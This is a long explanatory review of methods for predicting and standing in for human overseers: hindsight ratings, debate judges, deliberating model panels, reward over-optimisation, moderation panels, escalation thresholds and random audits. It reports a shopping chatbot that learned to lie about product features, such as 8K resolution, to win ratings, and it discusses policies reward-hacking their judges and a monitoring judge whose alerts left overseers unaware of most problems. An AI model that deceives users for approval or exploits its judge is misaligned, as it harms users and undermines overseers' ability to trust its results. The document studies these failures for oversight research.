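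The team trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In each scenario, the chatbot was given a table of three options, with a price and eight features for each, and the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, who rated the service, and also served as the world model. For each task, the team collected 11,000 of the larger model's preferences between two versions of the service. Some chatbots were trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

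The team scored *true utility* as 0 for a user who bought nothing and −1 for one who bought something that failed the requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $800 when a $600 television would have met the requirement scored 0.75.

With immediate ratings, the simulated users' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and in the same example the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

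Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping advisers on 200 people, 100 for each version. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
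| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two advisers apart at the end of the chat, although the first left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The first adviser had learned to mislead a simulated user, and it misled real people too. So the language model playing the user simulated people's quick reactions well enough to reproduce this failure.

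The study used only ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot replies written in advance, so the very small p-values probably overstate how certain the result is for shopping in general. Although the model was trained only on shopping, the benefit extended to some other tasks. On a benchmark of made-up facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

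The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because the evaluator only had to learn facts listed in a table, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. No such table exists for the effects of a transit plan over twenty years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

### Do simulated judges change their minds as people do?

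A judge that stands in for a deliberating person should respond to arguments roughly as that person would. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how 507 people and eight language models respond to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each judge picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Debates were at most 600 words long, so the human judges gave their final verdicts after minutes of reading. About half of the human judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

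The team gave models prior beliefs by writing a correct or false general belief into the instructions, sometimes with an invented person's age and background. In the three open models, they also adjusted the internal activations to strengthen the belief. Some models received no belief.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a belief | 50.3% | 60.1% |
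| GPT-4o, given a belief | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given a belief | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, given a belief | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a belief | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no belief | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no belief | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People gained 16 points. Changes for the five commercial models given a belief ranged from a loss of about two points to a gain of ten, and only the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were statistically significant. Most of the small open models got worse. Gemma-3-4B, given no belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

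The paper's title is therefore too strong for some of the models. The percentages for people imply about 92 judges, so the margin of error on their gain is probably more than ten points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain could be as large as theirs. Carro and colleagues call the results for models mixed.

The averages hide how the models treated their assigned beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before reading the debate and 8.1% after. GPT-5.2 with a false belief dropped from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Part of this may come from the instructions, which asked the model to answer authentically from the assigned point of view and also to give it up if the debate offered strong enough reasons. A model may follow the first instruction so closely that it changes its mind less readily than the person it is imitating. Deliberation matters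 a great deal when an overseer starts out mistaken, but a simulation of that overseer may never correct the mistake.

Models without a belief have the opposite problem. Most of the facts were probably in their training data, and the models started at about 85%, so they can't stand in for someone who is learning about the subject from the debate.

### Groups of models that deliberate

Researchers have tried having models talk to each other, as panels of people do. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. The team scored each group's median forecast by log loss, where lower is better.

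When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together from the same information, the loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, though that change could be due to chance. The evidence for the 4% gain is also weak, because its p-value of 0.017 was the only significant one in four comparisons and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

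In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested language models with a method they had developed for people. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds, until they agreed on an answer. On photographs of jars full of disks, the agreed estimate was more accurate than the average of the three opening estimates. Groups of people have shown the same pattern on estimation questions. Showing the models each other's estimates without a conversation helped less.

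Their second task is closer to predicting an overseer. The models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2024, half accepted for a talk and half rejected, and the team compared the ratings with the conference's decisions. Deliberation brought the ratings closer to those decisions than averaging did. Some of the reported p-values, as small as 10⁻⁸³, exaggerate the evidence because they come from comparing thousands of random resamples of the same ratings. The more informative comparison is between each group's agreed rating and the average of its own opening ratings, which showed an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The test left out the middling papers, on which human committees disagree most, and the conference's decisions were already public.

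In a third task, the models looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' actions. Deliberation helped on the 25 records that contained sabotage, but the models made almost no errors for deliberation to correct on the harmless ones.

Carro and colleagues also found that copies of a single model gained nothing from deliberating. They saw one reason in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges gave way more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models with invented personas, minority judges gave way more often when they were wrong.

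People did not behave like the copies. Groups of two to four people who read a debate and then discussed it were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A team that simulates a panel by running one model several times may therefore see the copies converge on a worse answer when a real panel would not have converged.

All these studies compare accuracy before and after deliberation. Predicting how opinions shift is a different task, and *deliberative polls* offer a natural test of it. In these polls, organisers survey a random group of citizens, give them balanced briefing material and time for discussion, and then survey them again. *Predicting the Outcome of Deliberative Democracy* (McKillop, 2019) proposes research on the related problem named in its title.

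A good test would give a model the first survey and the briefing material and ask it to predict the second survey. The baseline should be a prediction that nobody changes their mind, which can be hard to beat. If support for a tax rises from 40% to 46%, this baseline is only six points off. A model can also predict the total correctly without predicting who changed their mind. The same six-point rise could come from 15% of people moving towards the tax and 9% moving away from it. A team that wants to predict one overseer's judgment needs a model that can predict these individual changes.

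### Matching the answer key or matching the overseer

Benchmarks for language-model judges mostly measure agreement with an answer key, which may differ from what a particular overseer would conclude. Some use the choices of many unidentified people as the key, which comes closer to an overseer's judgment but still isn't any particular person's judgment.

The debate results show how far apart the standards can be. GPT-5.2 without a belief ended up right on 90.4% of the statements, and people on 57.6%. If both judged the same statements, GPT-5.2 could agree with the people on at most about 67% of them, namely the 57.6% that people got right plus the 9.6% that GPT-5.2 got wrong. So GPT-5.2 is the better judge for a developer who wants a policy to learn the facts, but it would be a poor guide to what these people would conclude after reading a debate. With days to research the statements, people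 would probably come closer to the answer key.

Testing how well a judge matches the overseer requires the overseer's own verdicts on new cases, with some cases repeated to find the highest accuracy a judge could reach. Training requires far more verdicts. At five hours each, the 11,000 preferences that Liang and colleagues collected for each task would take an overseer 55,000 hours. In practice, developers make up the rest with labels that are quicker to collect, such as votes or another model's choices, and the judge then simulates whoever or whatever produced them.

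### Training hard against the judge

Step 5 of the loop changes the answers that the judge evaluates. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy will learn to give more answers of that kind, because they earn more reward. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking.

Selecting answers by a judge's score is enough to make the score overstate their quality. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation. If the policy writes ten answers and the team keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.2, half from quality and half from error. With 1,000 answers, the top score averages 4.6, split the same way, so the gap between score and quality roughly doubles. Quality still improves in this example because the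 judge's errors have the same spread for every answer. If the judge makes bigger errors on unusual answers, searching through more answers turns up more of these, and the quality of the chosen answer can fall.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this relation using a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the "true" quality of any answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* in terms of K, the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those it gave before training. True quality at first rises in proportion to √K, then levels off or declines beyond some value of K. For a policy that picks the best of N answers, K is roughly log N − 1 (natural log). Going from the best of 16 to the best of 8,192 raises K from 1.8 to 8.0, which should about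 double the gain if the √K relation still holds.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model, in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve and the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain in true quality can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

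- σ is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers.
- p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. It is a rough measure of how much comparisons made on one question help with another.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, training the policy harder cannot raise the limit and only gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors.

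Suppose an overseer has provided 200 comparisons and all of them are relevant to the question, so p is 1. The second term is then about 6, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,100 answers. If p is 0.1, the term is 3.7, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 110. Doubling the comparisons from 200 to 400 raises the maximum gain by only about 6% when p is 1, and takes another 1,000 hours of the overseer's time.

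Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to define true quality and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest judge, a rule based on log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The preferences came from a model, and the experiments involved only selecting among answers that a fixed model had already written. Aouad and colleagues name tests with human preferences and with actual training as the next steps.

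### Do reasoning judges hold up better?

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories and compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that only give the answer. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, labelled by which story had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this model as the reference for quality and as the source of labels for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

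On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak quality, as scored by the reference. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more quality after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges.

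More accurate versions of the same judge could train worse policies too. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. A team that chooses its judge by accuracy on old verdicts may therefore choose one that trains a worse policy.

These results don't establish that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods. The reference was also an answer-only model from the same family, so its preferences may resemble those of the answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues checked part of the result by having another large model compare the best stories from both kinds of policy on 80 prompts. The Elo gaps in those settings imply that the answer-only side should win about three quarters of the comparisons, but it won 42 of 80, with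 a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Much of the advantage therefore seems to depend on which model does the judging. The stories also became less varied despite the high scores. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side opened with the same line.

### Remedies and their limits

Developers usually limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, and Aouad and colleagues' rule is a guide to setting that limit. But a limit can be too tight. When Raychev and colleagues relaxed theirs in stages, the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the loosest setting they tried was the best. Finding the right setting requires some measure of true quality, which the developers lack.

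Another remedy is to train several judges and use the lowest score, or to subtract a penalty when they disagree. This helps only when the judges make different mistakes, and judges trained on the same overseer's verdicts are likely to share some. Cautious scoring also penalises good but unusual answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

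Larger judges helped in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the 14-billion-parameter judge gave the best result. A larger judge still learns any errors in the labels.

A team can also collect fresh verdicts on the policy's current answers and retrain the judge. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Each round also takes additional time from the overseer, whose fresh verdicts are what the team can use to detect a decline. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the last recorded step, so an audit at the peak would have missed the decline. Their follow-up check of 80 comparisons had a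 margin of error of about 11 points either way. If each comparison took five hours, a check of that size would take an overseer 400 hours.

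## Moderation panels, and when to ask people instead of predicting them

Because each fresh verdict takes hours of an overseer's time, a team has to choose which cases get one. Reddit's volunteer moderators face a similar choice on a smaller scale. Usually one moderator rules on a reported comment and the others never see the ruling. In two earlier studies, moderators who reviewed the same comments disagreed on 13% and 23% of them. Voting on every comment would make the rulings more consistent, but the volunteers don't have the time.

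### Venire

*Venire*, a system built by Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), predicts how each moderator on a team would rule on a comment. It recommends a panel vote only when the predictions are split or go against the first moderator's ruling.

The predictor is a version of BERT, an older language model, trained on past rulings. Each training example is a comment with an extra symbol in front that stands for the moderator who ruled on it. To judge a new comment, the system runs the model once per moderator, then calculates the predicted share of moderators who would remove the comment and the chance that two moderators picked at random would disagree. Koshy and colleagues could have trained a model to predict disagreement directly, but that requires several rulings on each comment, and moderation logs usually contain only one.

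They first tested the method on 107,620 social media comments that five people each had rated for toxicity. The model predicted individual ratings with 82% accuracy and the majority of the five with 87%. Predicting disagreement was harder. The raters split three to two on 30% of the comments, and the model predicted whether a comment would split them with 70% accuracy, no better than always predicting no split. Its disagreement scores were still somewhat informative, because a comment that split the raters scored higher than one that didn't 69% of the time.

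Koshy and colleagues then simulated moderation, using one randomly chosen rating as the first ruling. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. They measured consistency as how often the final ruling matched the majority of all five raters. When they sent panels the comments whose first ruling differed most from the predicted majority, reviewing just over 30% of comments gave nearly the same consistency as reviewing all of them. Sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement did not seem to improve consistency.

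A short calculation shows why, if the panel members come from the same five raters.

| How the five raters split | One rater matches the majority | A panel matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 70% |

A panel helps twice as much when one person dissents as when the raters are almost evenly divided. It helps most when the lone dissenter made the first ruling, which is the case the better strategy targets. Extra deliberation is therefore most useful where the existing answer is probably wrong. On the most divided comments, a panel mainly shows the team that the panelists disagree, though that may prompt the team to rewrite the rule.

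The second test was closer to real moderation. Koshy and colleagues paid 34 people to apply a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating community. The model trained on 3,280 comments with one ruling each, as in a real moderation log. Its accuracy on individual rulings fell to 73%, and it had to send about 60% of comments to panels to match the consistency of universal review. The workers also guessed whether others would agree about each comment, with a small bonus for correct guesses. They were right 62% of the time, the same as the model.

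Koshy and colleagues also interviewed eight moderators before building the interface. Six wanted consistent rulings, but several worried about the extra work, and one thought building consensus was often not worth the effort. Another pointed out that if a panel takes three days to decide, the post is no longer active by then.

Six moderators then tried the finished system on real comments while pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. All six started panels when they were unsure, and five considered starting one when the model's prediction differed from their own ruling. Four treated a matching prediction as a reason not to start a panel. This saves work, but mistakes that the moderator and the model share go unreviewed. Such mistakes may be common when the model has learned from the same team's rulings. No community used the system during the study, so its effect on real decisions is unknown.

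### Choosing whose judgment to predict

Venire predicts the judgments of whoever is on the moderation team, while *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose whose judgments to predict. It uses the same toxicity ratings, which come with information such as each rater's gender, race and politics. The user fills 12 jury seats, for example with six women and six men, and the system predicts how each juror would rate a comment. According to Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the system draws 100 different juries that fit the description and reports the median jury's verdict.

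On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 on average. A standard model that gives one answer for everybody missed by 0.90, and a version given only the raters' demographic groups missed by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from people's own past ratings, not their demographics. The standard model did worst for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, while jury learning's error for them was 0.65.

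Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to design juries, and 16 of the designs were usable. These juries included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool of raters and changed the decision on 14% of comments. So the choice of jury matters a lot, although the study can't establish which jury was right.

The simulated jurors don't discuss anything. Their verdict is an average of predicted quick ratings, so it predicts a fast judgment, even though the word "jury" suggests a slow one. The spread among the 100 juries reflects only which raters the system drew, so it can be narrow even if the model is wrong about nearly every juror.

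A third design predicts the rulings of one central team. *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (Coppola, 2020) proposes training a model on an editorial team's rulings, with the identities of the users who flagged each message as inputs. The platform removes a message only if the editors have ruled against it or the model predicts with high enough probability that they would. This is close to Christiano's virtual moderation. Coppola built only a basic version, which uses the number of flags to decide what the editors review first, and reported no results. The design also needs at least one reliable user to flag each bad message, because the model makes no prediction until a message is flagged.

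### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose that a deliberation costs 50 and a wrong decision costs 400. If the prediction is right with probability p, relying on it costs 400 × (1 − p) on average, while asking people costs 50. Relying is cheaper when

400 × (1 − p) < 50, that is, when p > 1 − 50/400 = 0.875

The team should therefore use the prediction only when it is more than 87.5% likely to be right, and escalate the rest. In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error.

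If leaving up a threat costs 400, removing a harmless joke costs 100, and asking people costs 50, a predicted "keep" needs 87.5% confidence to be used without asking, and a predicted "remove" needs only 50%. This rule assumes that the people who deliberate are always right. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to 50 + 0.05 × 400 = 70, and the threshold for "keep" falls to 82.5%. It falls further on cases where a second panel would often reach a different verdict, as happened at NeurIPS.

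The threshold works only if the predictor is well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them. The team relies on these predictions because their expected cost is 40 per case, compared with 50 for asking people. The actual cost is 0.2 × 400 = 80, so the team loses 30 per case. If a model instead gives 80% confidence but is right 95% of the time, the team pays 50 for deliberation when relying on the prediction would have cost 20, which also loses 30 per case.

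If the model is too cautious, the team will notice, because people deliberate on the escalated cases and find that the predictions were nearly always right. The team won't notice overconfidence, because it accepts the model's answers without getting human verdicts to compare them with.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applied a cost rule to content moderation by language models. The team trained a small second model to estimate whether the language model's answer was right, using signals such as its stated confidence and the probabilities it gave to each possible answer. The language model could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, which sends the case to senior reviewers, or that the policy didn't cover the case, which prompts a change in the policy. Asking the language model to reason step by step before answering made its confidence too high,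 so the team left signals collected that way out of its results.

They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers the company would lose. By these estimates, a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, so the rule above would accept any prediction with more than a 36% chance of being right. Their own formula gives 68%, because it adds a cost for each error the system misses and also subtracts one for each error it catches, so errors count twice. Both calculations ignore harm to anyone who isn't a customer.

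### Thresholds with a guarantee

A model makes *selective predictions* when it answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The share of cases it answers is its *coverage*. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold for language-model judges so that their answers agree with people's at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

1. People label a few hundred cases from the same source as the future ones. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
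2. The judge answers each case and gives its confidence.
3. Starting with a very strict threshold, the team counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above it. From this count, it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
4. The team lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one at which the limit is still within the allowed rate.

The upper limit accounts for chance in the sample. Suppose 200 labelled cases are above the threshold and the team allows 10% disagreement. Finding 20 disagreements would match the target exactly, but the true rate could easily be higher. To be 90% confident that the true rate is at most 10%, the team can accept no more than 14 disagreements, or 7%.

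The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence that tends to be higher when the judge is right, but a poor measure makes the judge abstain too often. Jung and colleagues found that the judges' ordinary confidence was much too high, so they showed the judge a few past choices by one annotator, asked what that person would choose, repeated this for five annotators and averaged the answers. For GPT-4 on one set of chat answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 22 to about 10 points. The gap was still only 11 points when they gave the example choices random labels, so most of the improvement there came from asking several times with different examples rather than from imitating particular people.

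The full system starts with a small model and passes a case to a larger one only when the small model's confidence is too low. Jung and colleagues randomly split their data into labelled cases and test cases 1,000 times and recorded how often agreement with people reached the target.

| Method | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: runs that reached 90% agreement | Chat answers: coverage | Chat answers: runs that reached 85% agreement |
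|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 answers when its confidence is at least the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the raw error rate on labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full method with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The full method reached its target in about nine runs out of ten, as designed. The threshold in the third row fitted the labelled cases equally well but missed the target about half the time, because it left no margin for chance variation. The guarantee comes with low coverage, since even the full method leaves roughly 40% of the cases to people.

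People also disagreed more about the cases the method did not answer. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on those it answered. So the method escalates many cases on which people are divided, where another opinion adds relatively little, as in Venire's simulation.

The people whose judgment matters must label the cases themselves. Most of Jung and colleagues' labels are preferences between two short texts, so the guarantee covers agreement with those preferences. If an overseer wanted the same guarantee for verdicts that take five hours each, collecting 500 labels would take 2,500 hours.

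The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same source in the same proportions. Suppose 80% of the accepted cases are simple complaints, where the judge agrees with people 95% of the time, and 20% are medical questions, where it agrees 70% of the time. Overall agreement is 90%. If medical questions become half of the accepted cases, agreement falls to 82.5%, although the judge and its threshold haven't changed. Its confidence may not change either, so detecting the drop would require new human labels. Even before the change, the 90% average hid much lower agreement on medical questions.

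Jung and colleagues set the threshold using answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. Agreement still reached the target in more than 90% of runs, but for a 90% target, coverage was only 31.8%. The change of chatbots was a fairly mild one, because the questions and the people's preferences came from the same collection. Answers from a chatbot trained to win the judge's approval would be a harder test.

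Later methods depend on similar assumptions. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare two answers in both orders and averages the results, which removes any preference for the answer shown first. Its error guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the labelled and new cases could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. With a 10% limit, the measured error rate was 9.7–9.9%, so even a small change in the cases could push it over the limit. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

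### Errors made with high confidence

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language-model judges tend to be overconfident, but their confidence is still useful. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge compared stories and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It rated its confidence 5 on 69 sets of stories, and on those it agreed with people 92.8% of the time. When it rated its confidence 4 and the human annotators were also confident, it agreed with them no more often than chance.

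*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) measured how many errors a confidence threshold would miss. JEV is a commercial model that returns only a probability for each possible answer and costs less than 1/200 as much as OpenAI's GPT-6. In comparisons of two answers, 12–21% of JEV's errors had a confidence of at least 90%, compared with 25–41% of GPT-6's. A team that asked people to check GPT-6's judgments only when its confidence was below 90% would therefore miss at least a quarter of its errors.

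These errors don't mean the threshold is too low. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, it was right 94.7% of the time. The remaining errors, about 200, cost 400 each, which averages 21 per item, less than the 50 it would cost to ask people. GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the same items, so passing them to the stronger model would not have helped.

A model's confidence is least useful when a wrong answer looks good. On pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately, JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6, and its confidence was worse at separating its errors from its correct answers. On free prose with no reference text, every language-model judge that Li and colleagues tested was confident but did little better than chance. Training a model against a judge tends to produce such polished wrong answers, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

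Agreement among several models is little evidence that a confident answer is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a model similar to JEV had made with high confidence, and the combined answer of three other language models repeated 73 of them. People therefore still have to check some confident answers, even when other models agree.

Where a model's confidence does predict whether it is right, using it to decide which cases to escalate can save a lot of money. Li and colleagues fixed a confidence threshold in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs. JEV handled 69% of them and GPT-6 the rest, and together they were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the price. On two harder tasks, where JEV alone was 14 points behind, the system escalated 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy. For those tasks, the team set each threshold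 on 100 labelled cases and, like Jung and colleagues, added a safety margin in case the sample was misleading by chance. Li and colleagues estimate that a threshold set on about 100 cases has a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy without the margin, and about a 5% chance with it. The correct answers in these tests came mostly from benchmarks, so the results don't establish how well JEV's confidence predicts disagreement with a particular overseer.

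### Why some random review must remain

Panel verdicts on escalated cases are an unrepresentative sample for retraining the predictor. Suppose a platform has 1,000 reported posts. The predictor confidently keeps 800 and escalates 200, and the panel removes 100 of the 200. If the panel had also reviewed the other 800, it would have removed 40 of them. The true removal rate is 14%, but the rate among the panel's verdicts is 50%. A model trained only on those verdicts would probably remove far too many posts. Its training data would also include none of the 40 posts that the old model confidently got wrong.

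Venire's training data has a related problem because moderators choose which cases to rule on. The log may contain few rulings by a given moderator on the kinds of comment that person avoids. Koshy and colleagues point out that testing the model on a held-back part of the log can't reveal the resulting errors, because that part has the same gaps. Venire also shows moderators its predictions, which may influence the rulings that later become training data.

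A judge can also detect problems without alerting the people who are supposed to review them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI agent that handles customer transactions, with a built-in judge to flag bad conversations. Human reviewers went through all the conversations, and the judge's alerts had covered well under a quarter of the systematic problems they found. The judge had often detected the others, but it had no suitable category for them and recorded 113 of 114 as problems with "brand voice". A team that looked only at the alerts would have concluded that the agent was doing well.

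The remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the confident cases too. In the platform example, the panel could review 40 of the 800 posts that the predictor kept, and would expect to find about two that the predictor should have removed. Each of the 40 stands for 20 posts, so the team counts each one 20 times when it retrains the model or estimates the removal rate. If the panel finds two, the estimate is 100 + 2 × 20 = 140 removals in 1,000 posts, which is the true 14%.

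The 40 random reviews cost the platform 1,200 more than relying on the predictor, because asking people costs 50 per post and relying on a confident prediction costs 0.05 × 400 = 20 on average. The reviews let the team find out when the predictor has become overconfident. If the error rate among the confident cases rose from 5% to 20%, the panel would find about eight errors in its sample instead of two. Relying on the predictor for all 800 posts would then cost 64,000, compared with 40,000 for asking people about all of them.
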